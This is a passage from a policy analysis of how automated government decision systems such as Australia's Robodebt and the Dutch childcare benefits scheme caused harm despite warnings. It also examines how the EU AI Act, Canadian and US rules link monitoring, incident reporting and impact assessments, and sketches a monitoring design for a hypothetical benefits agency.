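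Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly reports no income for them. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. It could then add a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing.

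A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), says that officials had compared tax and benefit records before Robodebt, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file, and reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

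The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) shows how early the warnings began.

| Date | Signal | Who knew | What they could infer | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | In a Human Services analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differ from the manual calculation | Staff developing the scheme | Averaging usually gives the wrong amount | Pressed ahead |
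| November 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law | Social Services, and Human Services by January 2015 | The scheme needs new legislation | Removed references to averaging from the proposal before ministers approved it in March 2015 |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of the 2,600 people in two pilots do not respond | Compliance managers | Most debts will rest on averaging alone | Did not send the written results to the department's head |
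| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warns that the process misses necessary information | Her managers, then the department's head | Staff cannot establish whether a debt is real | Did not engage with her concerns |
| December 2016 | Recipients, journalists and a national welfare body report wrong debts | Ministers and the public | The errors are widespread | Adjusted the process and attacked critics in the media |
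| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | Human Services lawyers | Every debt based on averaging alone is invalid | Accepted the ruling in that case and kept averaging in others |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice reaches the same conclusion | Some Social Services officials | The department should suspend the scheme or seek further advice at once | Never had the draft finalised |

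Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, made the decision. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that an appeal would have made the rulings public. Human Services did not appeal, so claimants with identical cases had no way of learning that others had won.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the scheme at the same time, and reported in April 2017 that its rules accurately reflected the legislation. The office apparently did not know about the previous month's tribunal decision. Social Services had at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and another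 had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. The Royal Commission had also referred four other people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared them of corrupt conduct.

Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's conclusion. The office also did not obtain its own legal advice or use its powers to compel answers when the documents contradicted each other. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited its report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section questioning the scheme's legality, then removed it after the head of Human Services objected.

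Two women finally forced the government to act by suing in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt within five days. It later cut the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The responsible minister did not learn of this until five weeks later, and the government announced the end of the practice three weeks after that.

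Five years had passed since the first legal advice, and 32 months since the tribunal decision. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.8 billion but cost the government a net A$565 million.

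### What each method would have caught

| Method | Childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The use of nationality and the harshness of full repayment | The unlawful calculation, which lawyers identified before launch |
| Statistical monitoring | Any disparity by nationality, but not the unfairness of the repayment rule | The inaccuracy of averaged debts, but probably not their illegality |
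| Reports from people affected | Unfair accusations, by 2014 at the latest | Wrong debts and the distress they caused, by late 2016 |
| Independent investigation | The treatment of one group of parents, in 2017 | The unlawful calculation, through the tribunal in 2017; the Ombudsman missed it |

An analyst who compared men with women, or people born in Australia with people born abroad, could easily have missed the central wrong in Robodebt, because the scheme applied the same unlawful calculation to everyone. An analyst who compared people whose earnings were steady with people whose earnings varied would have found a large difference, but would still have needed a lawyer to explain that the legislation required the calculation to use actual fortnightly income.

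The department's own success rate was misleading. About 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But both sides counted every debt the system raised as correct, and by late January 2017 the system had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people it had reviewed. Rechecking a sample against payslips would have been a far better test, and the 2014 analysis had already done something similar. Its figure of 95% does not show how large the differences were, but it was reason enough to investigate their size.

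A high reversal rate is good evidence that something is wrong, but a low one is reassuring only if the court is applying the right test. Tribunal reversals revealed the legal defect because Carney and some of his colleagues examined what the legislation required. In the Netherlands, the highest court agreed with the tax authority about full repayment, so an analyst would have seen parents losing and might have concluded that the decisions were sound.

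Dutch officials had better evidence of discrimination than of the repayment rule's illegality. Unlike DUO, the tax authority already held the data it needed to compare groups, so officials missed the discrimination at least partly because they did not look for it. The data protection authority reached its finding of discrimination only in 2020.

### Why warnings led nowhere

The Dutch and Australian governments both had strong reasons to want their schemes to succeed. After news in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were exploiting Dutch benefits, parliament demanded tougher checks, although the fraud had cost about €4 million over six years. In Australia, ministers had already counted Robodebt's savings in the budget, so an official who reported that the scheme was unlawful would also have exposed a budget shortfall.

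Bad news also weakened or dropped out as it moved upwards, which made it easier for each person along the way to say that nobody had told them. The Australian lawyers objected clearly in 2014, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not include their objection. The written results of the pilots never reached the head of the department, and the law firm's advice remained a draft even after Social Services had paid for it.

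Officials also treated evidence about a whole system as if it concerned only individual cases. When a tribunal ruled on a debt, Human Services recalculated that claimant's debt but did not change its method. The Dutch Ombudsman reported on one agency's clients, but government auditors did not examine the anti-fraud team's other cases until 2019.

Approval from one institution gave others a reason not to check for themselves. The Dutch tax authority could point to the Council of State, and Australian ministers could point to the Ombudsman. Such reliance can be reasonable, since a minister cannot personally recheck every legal question. But the Ombudsman had relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful, so ministers who cited the Ombudsman's report were largely relying on their own government.

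These cases strongly support the view that response can matter more than detection. Suppose the payroll fault at the benefits agency wrongly stops 90 payments a month to people with two jobs. The total harm before the agency fixes the fault is

$$\text{people harmed} = \text{people harmed per month} \times (\text{months to detect} + \text{months to respond})$$

If detection takes three months and the response takes two years, the fault harms 2,430 people. Cutting detection to a week would spare about 250 of them, while cutting the response to one month would spare 2,070.

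But the two scandals can't show how often the main problem is a failure to act on warnings. Governments set up inquiries when people suspect that somebody knew, so a violation that nobody has detected never gets one. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a warning look more distinctive than it did among hundreds of other complaints. By contrast, the minister stopped DUO's risk model as soon as journalists published their survey, so the main problem in that case was detection.

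Hindsight explains much less of why the Robodebt warnings look clear, because the government's own lawyers and a tribunal identified the exact defect. The Dutch evidence is more mixed, because the courts approved one of the main wrongs, which made it look lawful.

### When detection comes too late

At the Dutch parliament's request, the Venice Commission (2021), a group of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, examined why the checks on government had worked so poorly in the childcare case. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) summarises the Commission's view that the failures were serious and involved every branch of government, but that the rule of law worked in the end.

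The systems were stopped too late for some victims, such as the Dutch families whose children went into care. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after Robodebt raised debts against them. Where such harm is foreseeable, finding it quickly is not enough. One conclusion is that governments should not use some systems at all, particularly where an error can cost people their home or their children and they have no realistic way to contest it in time.

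A less drastic answer is to start with a small pilot, but a pilot protects people only if someone outside the project sees the results and must agree before the scheme expands. Robodebt's pilots showed that most people would not respond, so the full scheme would raise most of its debts by averaging people's income. Managers learned this in 2015 but still expanded the scheme.

If permission for an automated system expires after a year, the department has to argue for continuing it, whereas normally critics have to persuade the government to stop. If permission for Robodebt had expired a year after the scheme started in July 2015, the department would have had to justify it before the weekly letters began. This would still have been weak protection if officials had described the scheme as misleadingly as they did in their original proposal.

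A duty to stop on a serious warning would have been more powerful. If the law had required an agency to suspend any method that a tribunal ruled unlawful, until the agency won an appeal or parliament changed the law, Human Services would have had to stop averaging in March 2017. A department could try to avoid the duty by settling each case before a ruling, as it tried to do with Masterton, so written legal advice that a method is unlawful should also trigger the duty. However, some warnings will be wrong. Human Services said that members of the tribunal disagreed about averaging, and a single mistaken member could halt a lawful programme. That is tolerable for debt recovery, because a government can collect a valid debt six months late, but suspending a system that pays benefits could do more harm than the fault itself.

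The strongest precedent for stopping a system early is the SyRI judgment of 5 February 2020. Civil society groups, a trade union and two well-known writers brought the case. They did not have to identify a resident whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, because the State had to justify the interference with private life and could not do so while keeping the risk model secret. The court also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of bias that nobody could check. It held that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the State did not appeal.

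In effect, the court treated the inability to detect violations as a reason to stop. A claimant who must prove discrimination cannot win if the system conceals the proof. The same reasoning would not have ended Robodebt so easily, since many people knew roughly how it worked and the obstacle was getting a court to rule on it. In the SyRI judgment, the court accepted that governments may use new technology against fraud, so a similar system with better safeguards might survive. Even this early intervention came more than five years after the Council of State objected to the rules.

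### The reply that people do no better

When an agency stops using a system, somebody still has to choose whom to investigate, and people also violate rights. Much of the injustice in the Dutch scandal came from a team that presumed guilt, and most of the disparity at DUO arose after the software had scored the students. Human reasoning is also harder to inspect. An auditor can run the same application through software twice, changing only the nationality, but a caseworker who has seen the first version will recognise the second. Amsterdam only learned that its caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often because it was testing a model that might replace them.

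This is a good reason to monitor human decisions as closely as automated ones, but it does little to justify keeping a system that people have shown to be unlawful. The comparison also depends on what the people would do. Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for payslips. They could make mistakes, but they were looking for the right figure. They also worked slowly, which limited the damage. Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week, so a fault reached as many people in a week as it had previously reached in a year.

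Adding a person to an automated process may achieve nothing if the calculation they help to apply is unlawful. In early 2017 Human Services introduced a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but the calculation was still unlawful.

### What has changed since

Since a Council of State ruling in October 2019, the Dutch tax authority has been able to set childcare benefit in proportion to what parents paid. In 2020, Parliament added a hardship clause that lets officials make exceptions where the rules would be disproportionate. The government has also offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and in 2023 the data protection authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. These changes make a repeat of the all-or-nothing rule less likely. However, the pressure to combine government data continues. In 2024, the Senate approved a law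 on data sharing between authorities, which its opponents call "Super SyRI".

Australia's reforms address ignored warnings more directly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which respond to specific failures.

| Failure | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Officials left legal advice in draft | Finalise it within three months, or record the decision not to and the reasons |
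| Tribunal rulings stayed unpublished | Publish significant ones and bring them to senior officials' attention |
| Departments misled the Ombudsman | Impose a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations |
| Nobody independently checked the automated process | Set up or expand a body to monitor and audit automated decisions |

The three-month limit would have forced a recorded decision on the law firm's draft by November 2018, a year before the government stopped averaging. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. It did not accept the Commission's closing proposal to remove the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. By March 2026, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government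 had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

The argument about automation continues in Australia's disability support scheme. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that letting an algorithm control people's care will damage their lives. It is too early to test this critic's prediction. If a tribunal finds such a system unlawful, senior officials should now hear about the ruling sooner than they did in 2017, but none of the Royal Commission's recommendations would automatically make them stop using the system.

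## How the law connects monitoring to impact assessment

The law can require someone to look for harms to people that a system's impact assessment did not predict, require whoever finds one to report it to a body with the power to act, and require the deployer to revise the assessment. The EU AI Act imposes each of these duties to some extent, in nine articles that bind different organisations. Several of these articles give a role to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether AI systems follow the Act.

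| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage foreseeable risks, and further risks that monitoring reveals | December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system; tell the provider and the authority about risks and serious incidents | December 2027 |
| 27 | Certain deployers | Carry out a FRIA and update it | December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system in use | August 2026 |
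| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | August 2026 |
| 77 | Authority | Give bodies that protect fundamental rights the documents they need | August 2026 |
| 82 | Authority | Order changes to a system that follows the Act but still presents a risk | August 2026 |
| 85 | Authority | Take complaints into account | August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected, on request | August 2026 |

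### Why most of these duties have not started

All nine articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and amended the Act, postponing the duties in Articles 9, 26 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as public benefits, hiring and credit. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities were running late, and complying without them would have cost organisations much more.

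The other six articles kept the original date, but this probably makes little difference. The rule that determines which systems are high-risk is also delayed, so until December 2027 a duty to report incidents in high-risk systems applies to almost nothing.

Systems already in use have even longer to comply. The Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly after December 2027, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits agency launched its software today and nobody redesigned it, the payroll fault could stop payment on almost 4,000 valid claims before the Act required anything of the agency. The Act could never apply to a private lender's old credit model if its design stayed the same. The rule also gives providers a reason not to fix faults, because a correction might count as a significant change and make them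 subject to all the Act's duties.

Other laws apply in the meantime. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires an organisation to review its data protection impact assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes.

### Who has to look

Suppose the agency first uses its software in 2028, the software learned to score claims from past investigations, and it counts as high-risk. All nine articles then apply. The provider and the agency have both done their assessments, and neither foresaw the payroll fault.

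Article 9 requires the provider to analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before launch. After launch, the provider must also evaluate other risks that emerge from the data it collects under Article 72. Once it learns that a second payday in one month triggers a flag, it must deal with that risk, however hard it was to foresee. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reduce through the system's design or the information it supplies. That includes the payroll fault but not investigators' phone calls to employers, which have nothing to do with the software.

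The agency's own duty is narrower. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions recommend checking overall accuracy and comparing flag rates by sex and age, the agency can follow them every month without ever counting how many jobs each person has. It could easily miss the disparity at this stage.

The agency may choose to look further, which has been easier since July 2026. A new Article 4a lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. But the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

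Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months. The agency produces 5,000 flags in that time, which is enough for monitoring, but a small town that deletes its logs after six months will never have enough to detect a moderate disparity in a small group. The automatic logs may also omit investigators' findings, which are needed to tell which flags were wrong.

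### Half the evidence each

Even if an analyst at the agency notices the disparity, the agency and the provider could each study their own information for years without finding the fault. The agency knows that investigators cleared nine in ten of the flagged claims from people with two jobs, but it doesn't know why the software flagged them. The provider knows how the software compares monthly income with payroll data, but never sees the investigators' findings.

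The Act connects the two only loosely. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", and Article 72 requires the provider to analyse data that deployers "may" supply. An agency that reports briefly each year that the software works well would be hard to fault. The provider's analysis is also meant only to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and the payroll fault would barely change the overall accuracy figure.

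Sensitive data are even harder to combine. Article 4a forbids a deployer from passing them to anyone else, so an agency that found a disparity by ethnicity could give the provider the ratio but not the records behind it. This protects claimants' privacy, but the provider must then either trust the agency's calculation or find another way to check it.

A provider could pool data from all its customers, but its monitoring plan may determine whether it asks them for the right data. The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for these plans. Under the 2026 amendments, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. If that template includes investigation and appeal results, agencies and providers may start covering these results in their contracts.

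### When a disparity becomes a serious incident

The Act sets deadlines for reporting a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The deployer must tell the provider and the authority immediately. Under *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider then has at most 15 days to report to the authority, or 10 if someone has died.

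Parts of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would help claimants. Under the draft, a provider must still report when a human decision comes between the software and the harm, and its examples include a lender that refuses a loan because a scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. The agency therefore could not avoid the duty by pointing out that its staff suspend the payments. The draft defines "immediately" as within 24 hours for the deployer, and if the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

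Other parts of the draft would exclude many incidents. The draft would limit reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", although the Act does not say that an infringement has to be serious. The payroll fault stops payment on 1,080 valid claims a year, which is 13.5% of the claims from people with two jobs and about 0.5% of all claims. The draft gives no number for "large scale", so the agency could argue either way. The draft's examples concern characteristics such as ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood, and having two jobs is not obviously comparable. The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, so a provider could try to blame the investigators for not spotting the second payday.

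The Commission defends the threshold as a way to filter out the many reports that would require no action from authorities. That is reasonable, but the Commission also describes the duty as an early warning system, and the warning comes too late to be early if a fault must harm people on a large scale before anyone reports it.

The definition also causes difficulty because an infringement is a legal conclusion. Article 73 requires a provider to report once it is reasonably likely that the system caused the incident, but it makes no similar allowance for doubt about whether the law was broken. An agency that reports an infringement comes close to admitting that it acted unlawfully, so its lawyers will want to be sure first. They may also disagree about whether the agency became aware of the incident when the advice centre called, when the analyst found the disparity, or months later, when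 a lawyer gave an opinion. A breach of a national benefits statute is not in itself an infringement of EU law, although the same facts may also breach the GDPR.

DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the definition, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, finds the Act vague about what makes an incident serious. The guidance was meant to resolve this, and Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

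### The duty to suspend

Article 26 also has a lower threshold, which may prove more useful. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk to fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system. The deployer does not have to establish an infringement or count the victims. The provider must then investigate the causes with the deployer, which would combine the evidence each of them holds.

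This is the closest the Act comes to the automatic stop that might have ended Robodebt in 2017. But "risk" here means a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, and the agency is the first to judge whether a risk crosses that line. An agency with a savings target may prefer to call the disparity an anomaly it is still investigating rather than a risk.

After a serious incident, the provider must also preserve the evidence. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, software updates and changes to log files can count as such alterations. The agency can still restore payments the same day. But if the provider corrected the income comparison without telling the authorities, it would be harder to work out which earlier claims the fault had affected.

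### What the authorities can do

The authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. If the provider and the authority each took the full time allowed, about 22 days would pass, and the fault would stop payment on some 65 more valid claims. That is quick compared with Robodebt, and the law's deadlines are short enough, provided that somebody triggers them.

The market surveillance authority must pass reports about fundamental rights to the bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies. The original Article 77 would have let these bodies demand the documentation required by the Act directly from organisations. Under the amended version, they must request it from the authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The change may help a small equality body that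 doesn't know whom to ask, but a slow authority can now delay that body's investigation. If the documents don't show whether rights were violated, the body can ask the authority to arrange a technical test, which could quickly expose the payroll fault.

The provider may have followed every rule in the Act and still supplied software with this fault. Under Article 82, if the authority consults the relevant rights body and finds that a compliant system still presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must require the provider or the deployer to remove the risk.

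Supervision is also split if the provider built the software on its own general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office then supervises the provider, while the national authority supervises the agency. The provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's country. If a Portuguese agency used software from an Irish company, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority. The Portuguese authority would hear about the incident from the agency, but only if the agency decided there was something to report.

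### What a claimant can do

Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation could reveal the payroll fault sooner than any authority would find it. A claimant who reads that her income in March was twice what she declared would probably remember that she had two paydays that month. But she has to ask for the explanation, and the Act does not require the agency to notice when forty people ask about the same thing.

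Under Article 85, anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. The claimant knows that her payment stopped, but not necessarily that a provider neglected its risk management. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision or to her money. She still needs an appeal, a court or an ombudsman to get those.

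### Updating the assessment

By this stage the agency may have found the fault, reported it and repaid everyone, but its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) may still not mention people with two jobs. The European Commission explains that a deployer must update the FRIA if the deployer "considers" that one of the required elements has changed or is out of date. There is no fixed schedule for updates, and neither a serious incident nor a successful complaint automatically requires one.

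A list of risks that omits a known one is clearly out of date, but the agency decides whether an update is needed. It could still argue that nothing has changed, because the fault was there on the first day and the process, the claimants and the software are the same as before. Article 27 also does not expressly require the deployer to notify the authority of later updates.

The 2026 amendments let a FRIA refer to sections of the data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. This could strengthen the connection with monitoring, because the GDPR requires a review of that assessment when the risk changes, whether or not the deployer thinks it has changed. It could also leave the FRIA referring to a section that someone else has since rewritten. Much will depend on whether the same person maintains both documents.

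### Canada and the United States

Canada's directive on automated decision-making makes the department that uses a system responsible for both monitoring it and assessing its impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, amended in June 2025, requires departments to monitor results on a schedule to guard against "unintentional outcomes". They must also review and update the impact assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A department that discovers a payroll fault between reviews might not revise its assessment until the next one, but it can't skip that review by deciding that nothing has changed.

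The monitoring must also check that the system complies with the legislation behind the programme. If a similar rule had applied to Robodebt, officials would have had to check regularly whether averaging matched the statute. The directive includes rule-based systems, so it would have applied to Robodebt's calculation and to DUO's points formula. The EU AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably would not have applied to either.

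Canada also deals better with the divided evidence. When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it for an audit or investigation and to let outsiders review it. An agency could use that right to examine the income comparison without waiting for the provider to cooperate.

The directive's weakness is enforcement. A department that finds a violation has no duty under the directive to report it to an independent body. It must publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives, but this could describe savings without mentioning the violation. The Treasury Board decides the consequences of breaking the directive, within its legal powers, so the government supervises itself. Since departments have to publish their assessments, outsiders could test compliance by comparing successive versions. If monitoring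 and assessment are connected, some later versions should list harms that the first one missed.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to complete an impact assessment that included plans for reassessment. It then had to monitor the system for harmful effects and unforeseen circumstances. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop using systems that did not meet the requirements, but their chief AI officers could waive individual requirements. The memorandum did not bind the states, which run much of the country's benefits system.

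### Feedback loop or paperwork

Two features of these rules support reading them as a working feedback loop. Article 9 explicitly requires providers to manage the risks they learn about through monitoring, and the same authority receives the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the provider's incident reports. An official who reads both would see that the agency never considered people with two jobs, and could ask why.

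Sceptics see the monitoring plan and the FRIA as separate documents, since the provider writes the first and the deployer writes the second, at different times and for different reasons. The provider's information feeds into the FRIA before launch, but nothing guarantees that later discoveries will be added. The authority may hold both documents, but no rule requires anyone to compare them. Selbst's objection to relying on an organisation's discretion also applies here, since the Act leaves the deployer to judge whether there is a risk and whether its assessment is out of date.

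| | EU provider | EU deployer | Canadian department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it look for harms nobody predicted? | Yes, in data about the system's performance | Only as far as the provider's instructions go | Yes |
| Must it tell an outside authority? | Yes, about risks and serious incidents | Yes, about risks and serious incidents | Not under the directive |
| Must it revise its assessment? | Yes | If it considers the assessment out of date | On a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change |

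On the legal text alone, the optimists are largely right about providers, and the sceptics are largely right about deployers. The gap in the rules for deployers is serious because many unexpected harms arise from how an organisation uses a system, as when DUO's staff chose whom to visit. A provider's risk management would not normally cover those choices. The FRIA should cover them, but it has the weakest rule on updating.

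The rules may work better or worse in practice than their text suggests, and nobody can observe this in the EU before 2028. The evidence so far, such as Utrecht's lack of follow-up and the patchy compliance with New York's Local Law 144, supports the sceptics. But neither case tested rules like the AI Act's, which come with a regulator and a duty to suspend.

The most useful figure to collect after 2027 will be the number of FRIAs that deployers revise to add a harm they had missed. The number of incident reports will be harder to interpret, because a low figure could mean that systems are safe, that the reporting threshold is high, or that lawyers are cautious. Legislators could also close much of the gap between monitoring and impact assessment by adding one sentence to Article 27. It would require deployers to update the FRIA and send the new version to the authority whenever an investigation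 confirms a harm that the assessment did not list.

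## Designing monitoring that can find unexpected violations

The AI Act largely lets deployers decide how hard to look for harms that nobody predicted. If the benefits agency wants to look properly, it has to choose what evidence to collect, who examines it, how much evidence justifies action and how quickly to respond. All the agency's figures here, including the costs, are invented.

### Which evidence to collect

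No single source covers every way in which a violation can be unanticipated, so the agency combines five.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log, compared between groups every month, plus random checks of 1,000 unflagged claims | Unexpected victims | 380 |
| Complaints, calls, appeals and staff remarks, read together every week, plus phone calls to 300 claimants whose payments stopped | New kinds of harm | 220 |
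| Whole case files, 60 a month | New kinds of harm, and wrongs done to everyone alike | 290 |
| A dated list of changes to the software, data, staffing and order of checks | Unexpected causes | 20 |
| A list of legal advice, tribunal rulings and outside objections, with a written answer to each | Problems that surprise only the agency | 20 |

This takes a little over four full-time staff. The two lists are by far the cheapest items. HMRC could have used one to notice that its payroll check had moved, and Australian officials could have used the other to see that nobody had answered the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt. The random checks are the most expensive item, but the agency needs them to calculate a false-flag rate. A small town could not afford all this and would have to share a unit with others.

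Appeals can show that a forecast of errors was too low, even if few people appeal. Suppose the impact assessment predicted that investigators would wrongly reject no more than 100 claims a year. They reject 4,520 claims, and 140 of the 300 claimants who appeal win. If the tribunal is right, investigators made at least 140 errors, more than the forecast allowed. But the agency can't conclude that 47% of all rejections were errors, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation by online platforms, says that appeals are too biased for estimating an error rate but can still refute a claim about it.

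### Telling claimants

People can report a problem more easily if they know that software was involved and whom to contact. The agency puts a notice on its website and on every claim form, but it relies mainly on the letter it sends when it stops a payment. Almost nobody would see the website notice, and the form reaches people months before most of them have anything to report. In the letter, the agency explains that software selected the claim, describes the mismatch, lists the documents that would resolve it, and gives a link and a phone number for reporting anything that went wrong. It also promises that a report will not affect the claim.

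A fraudster could learn something from such a letter, but an honest claimant needs the same information to answer it. The agency leaves out the score and the threshold.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, also treats telling people about the software as the first step towards transparency. Its framework for governments applies the human rights standards of the Inter-American Commission and Court. The framework does not specify how to word a letter, but the agency can test wordings by sending each of two versions to 2,000 randomly chosen claimants. If 40 people respond to one version and 80 to the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

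### Reading files without a checklist

Each month a lawyer and a caseworker from another office read 60 complete files, including letters, call notes and whatever the claimant wrote. Forty are chosen at random from claims on which the agency stopped payment. The readers pick the other 20 because something looks odd, such as a very long stop in payment or a claimant who suddenly stopped replying. Over a year, the 480 random files have a 99% chance of including at least one example of a defect that affects 1% of such cases, though a reader still has to recognise it.

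The readers work separately. Each first writes half a page on what happened to the claimant, what seemed strange, and whether they would be comfortable explaining the decision to her. They then answer five fixed questions: whether a law authorised the stop, whether the letter gave reasons, whether the claimant could respond, how long she went without money, and whether the result was right. The agency needs the fixed questions to compare one year with another, but they come second because, in our judgment, readers who started with them would tend to look only for those five things.

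The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, shows how a fixed measure can go wrong. According to *Quality review of mass adjudication*, a study of nearly 600,000 cases, staff attorneys spent almost 15 years reviewing a random 5–10% of judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than in 2017. The researchers dispute that figure in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Ames, who used to run the reviews, called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, 2019). GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, later found that the Board checked drafts for errors it had defined itself and had not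 fully examined the causes of common errors.

Ray and Lubbers (2015) report better results in *A Government Success Story*. They credit the analysis of case data with significant improvements in disability decisions at the US Social Security Administration, although Ray was an official there. The agency also ran five types of review of its hearing decisions. GAO found that it had spent at least $11 million on them in fiscal year 2016 without evaluating whether they worked, and had cut back two of them when it needed the staff elsewhere. These cases are good evidence that an accuracy figure can mislead and that reviews are easy to cut, but they do not test whether open reading works better.

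Open reading is also hard to audit, because a manager can't easily tell from half a page whether a reader was careful. The agency can borrow a technique from airport security that the EDPS describes in its 2025 analysis of human oversight. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. The agency could add two altered files a month, each with a defect unknown to the readers. If they find 15 of the 24 in a year, they are missing more than a third, though this only measures how well they find defects that somebody thought to plant.

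### Why investigators may not notice

An investigator already examines every flagged claim, but the EDPS gives many reasons to doubt that investigators will spot every fault in the software. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were. Explanations do not necessarily help. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect recommendations led to worse choices when they came with a simple explanation.

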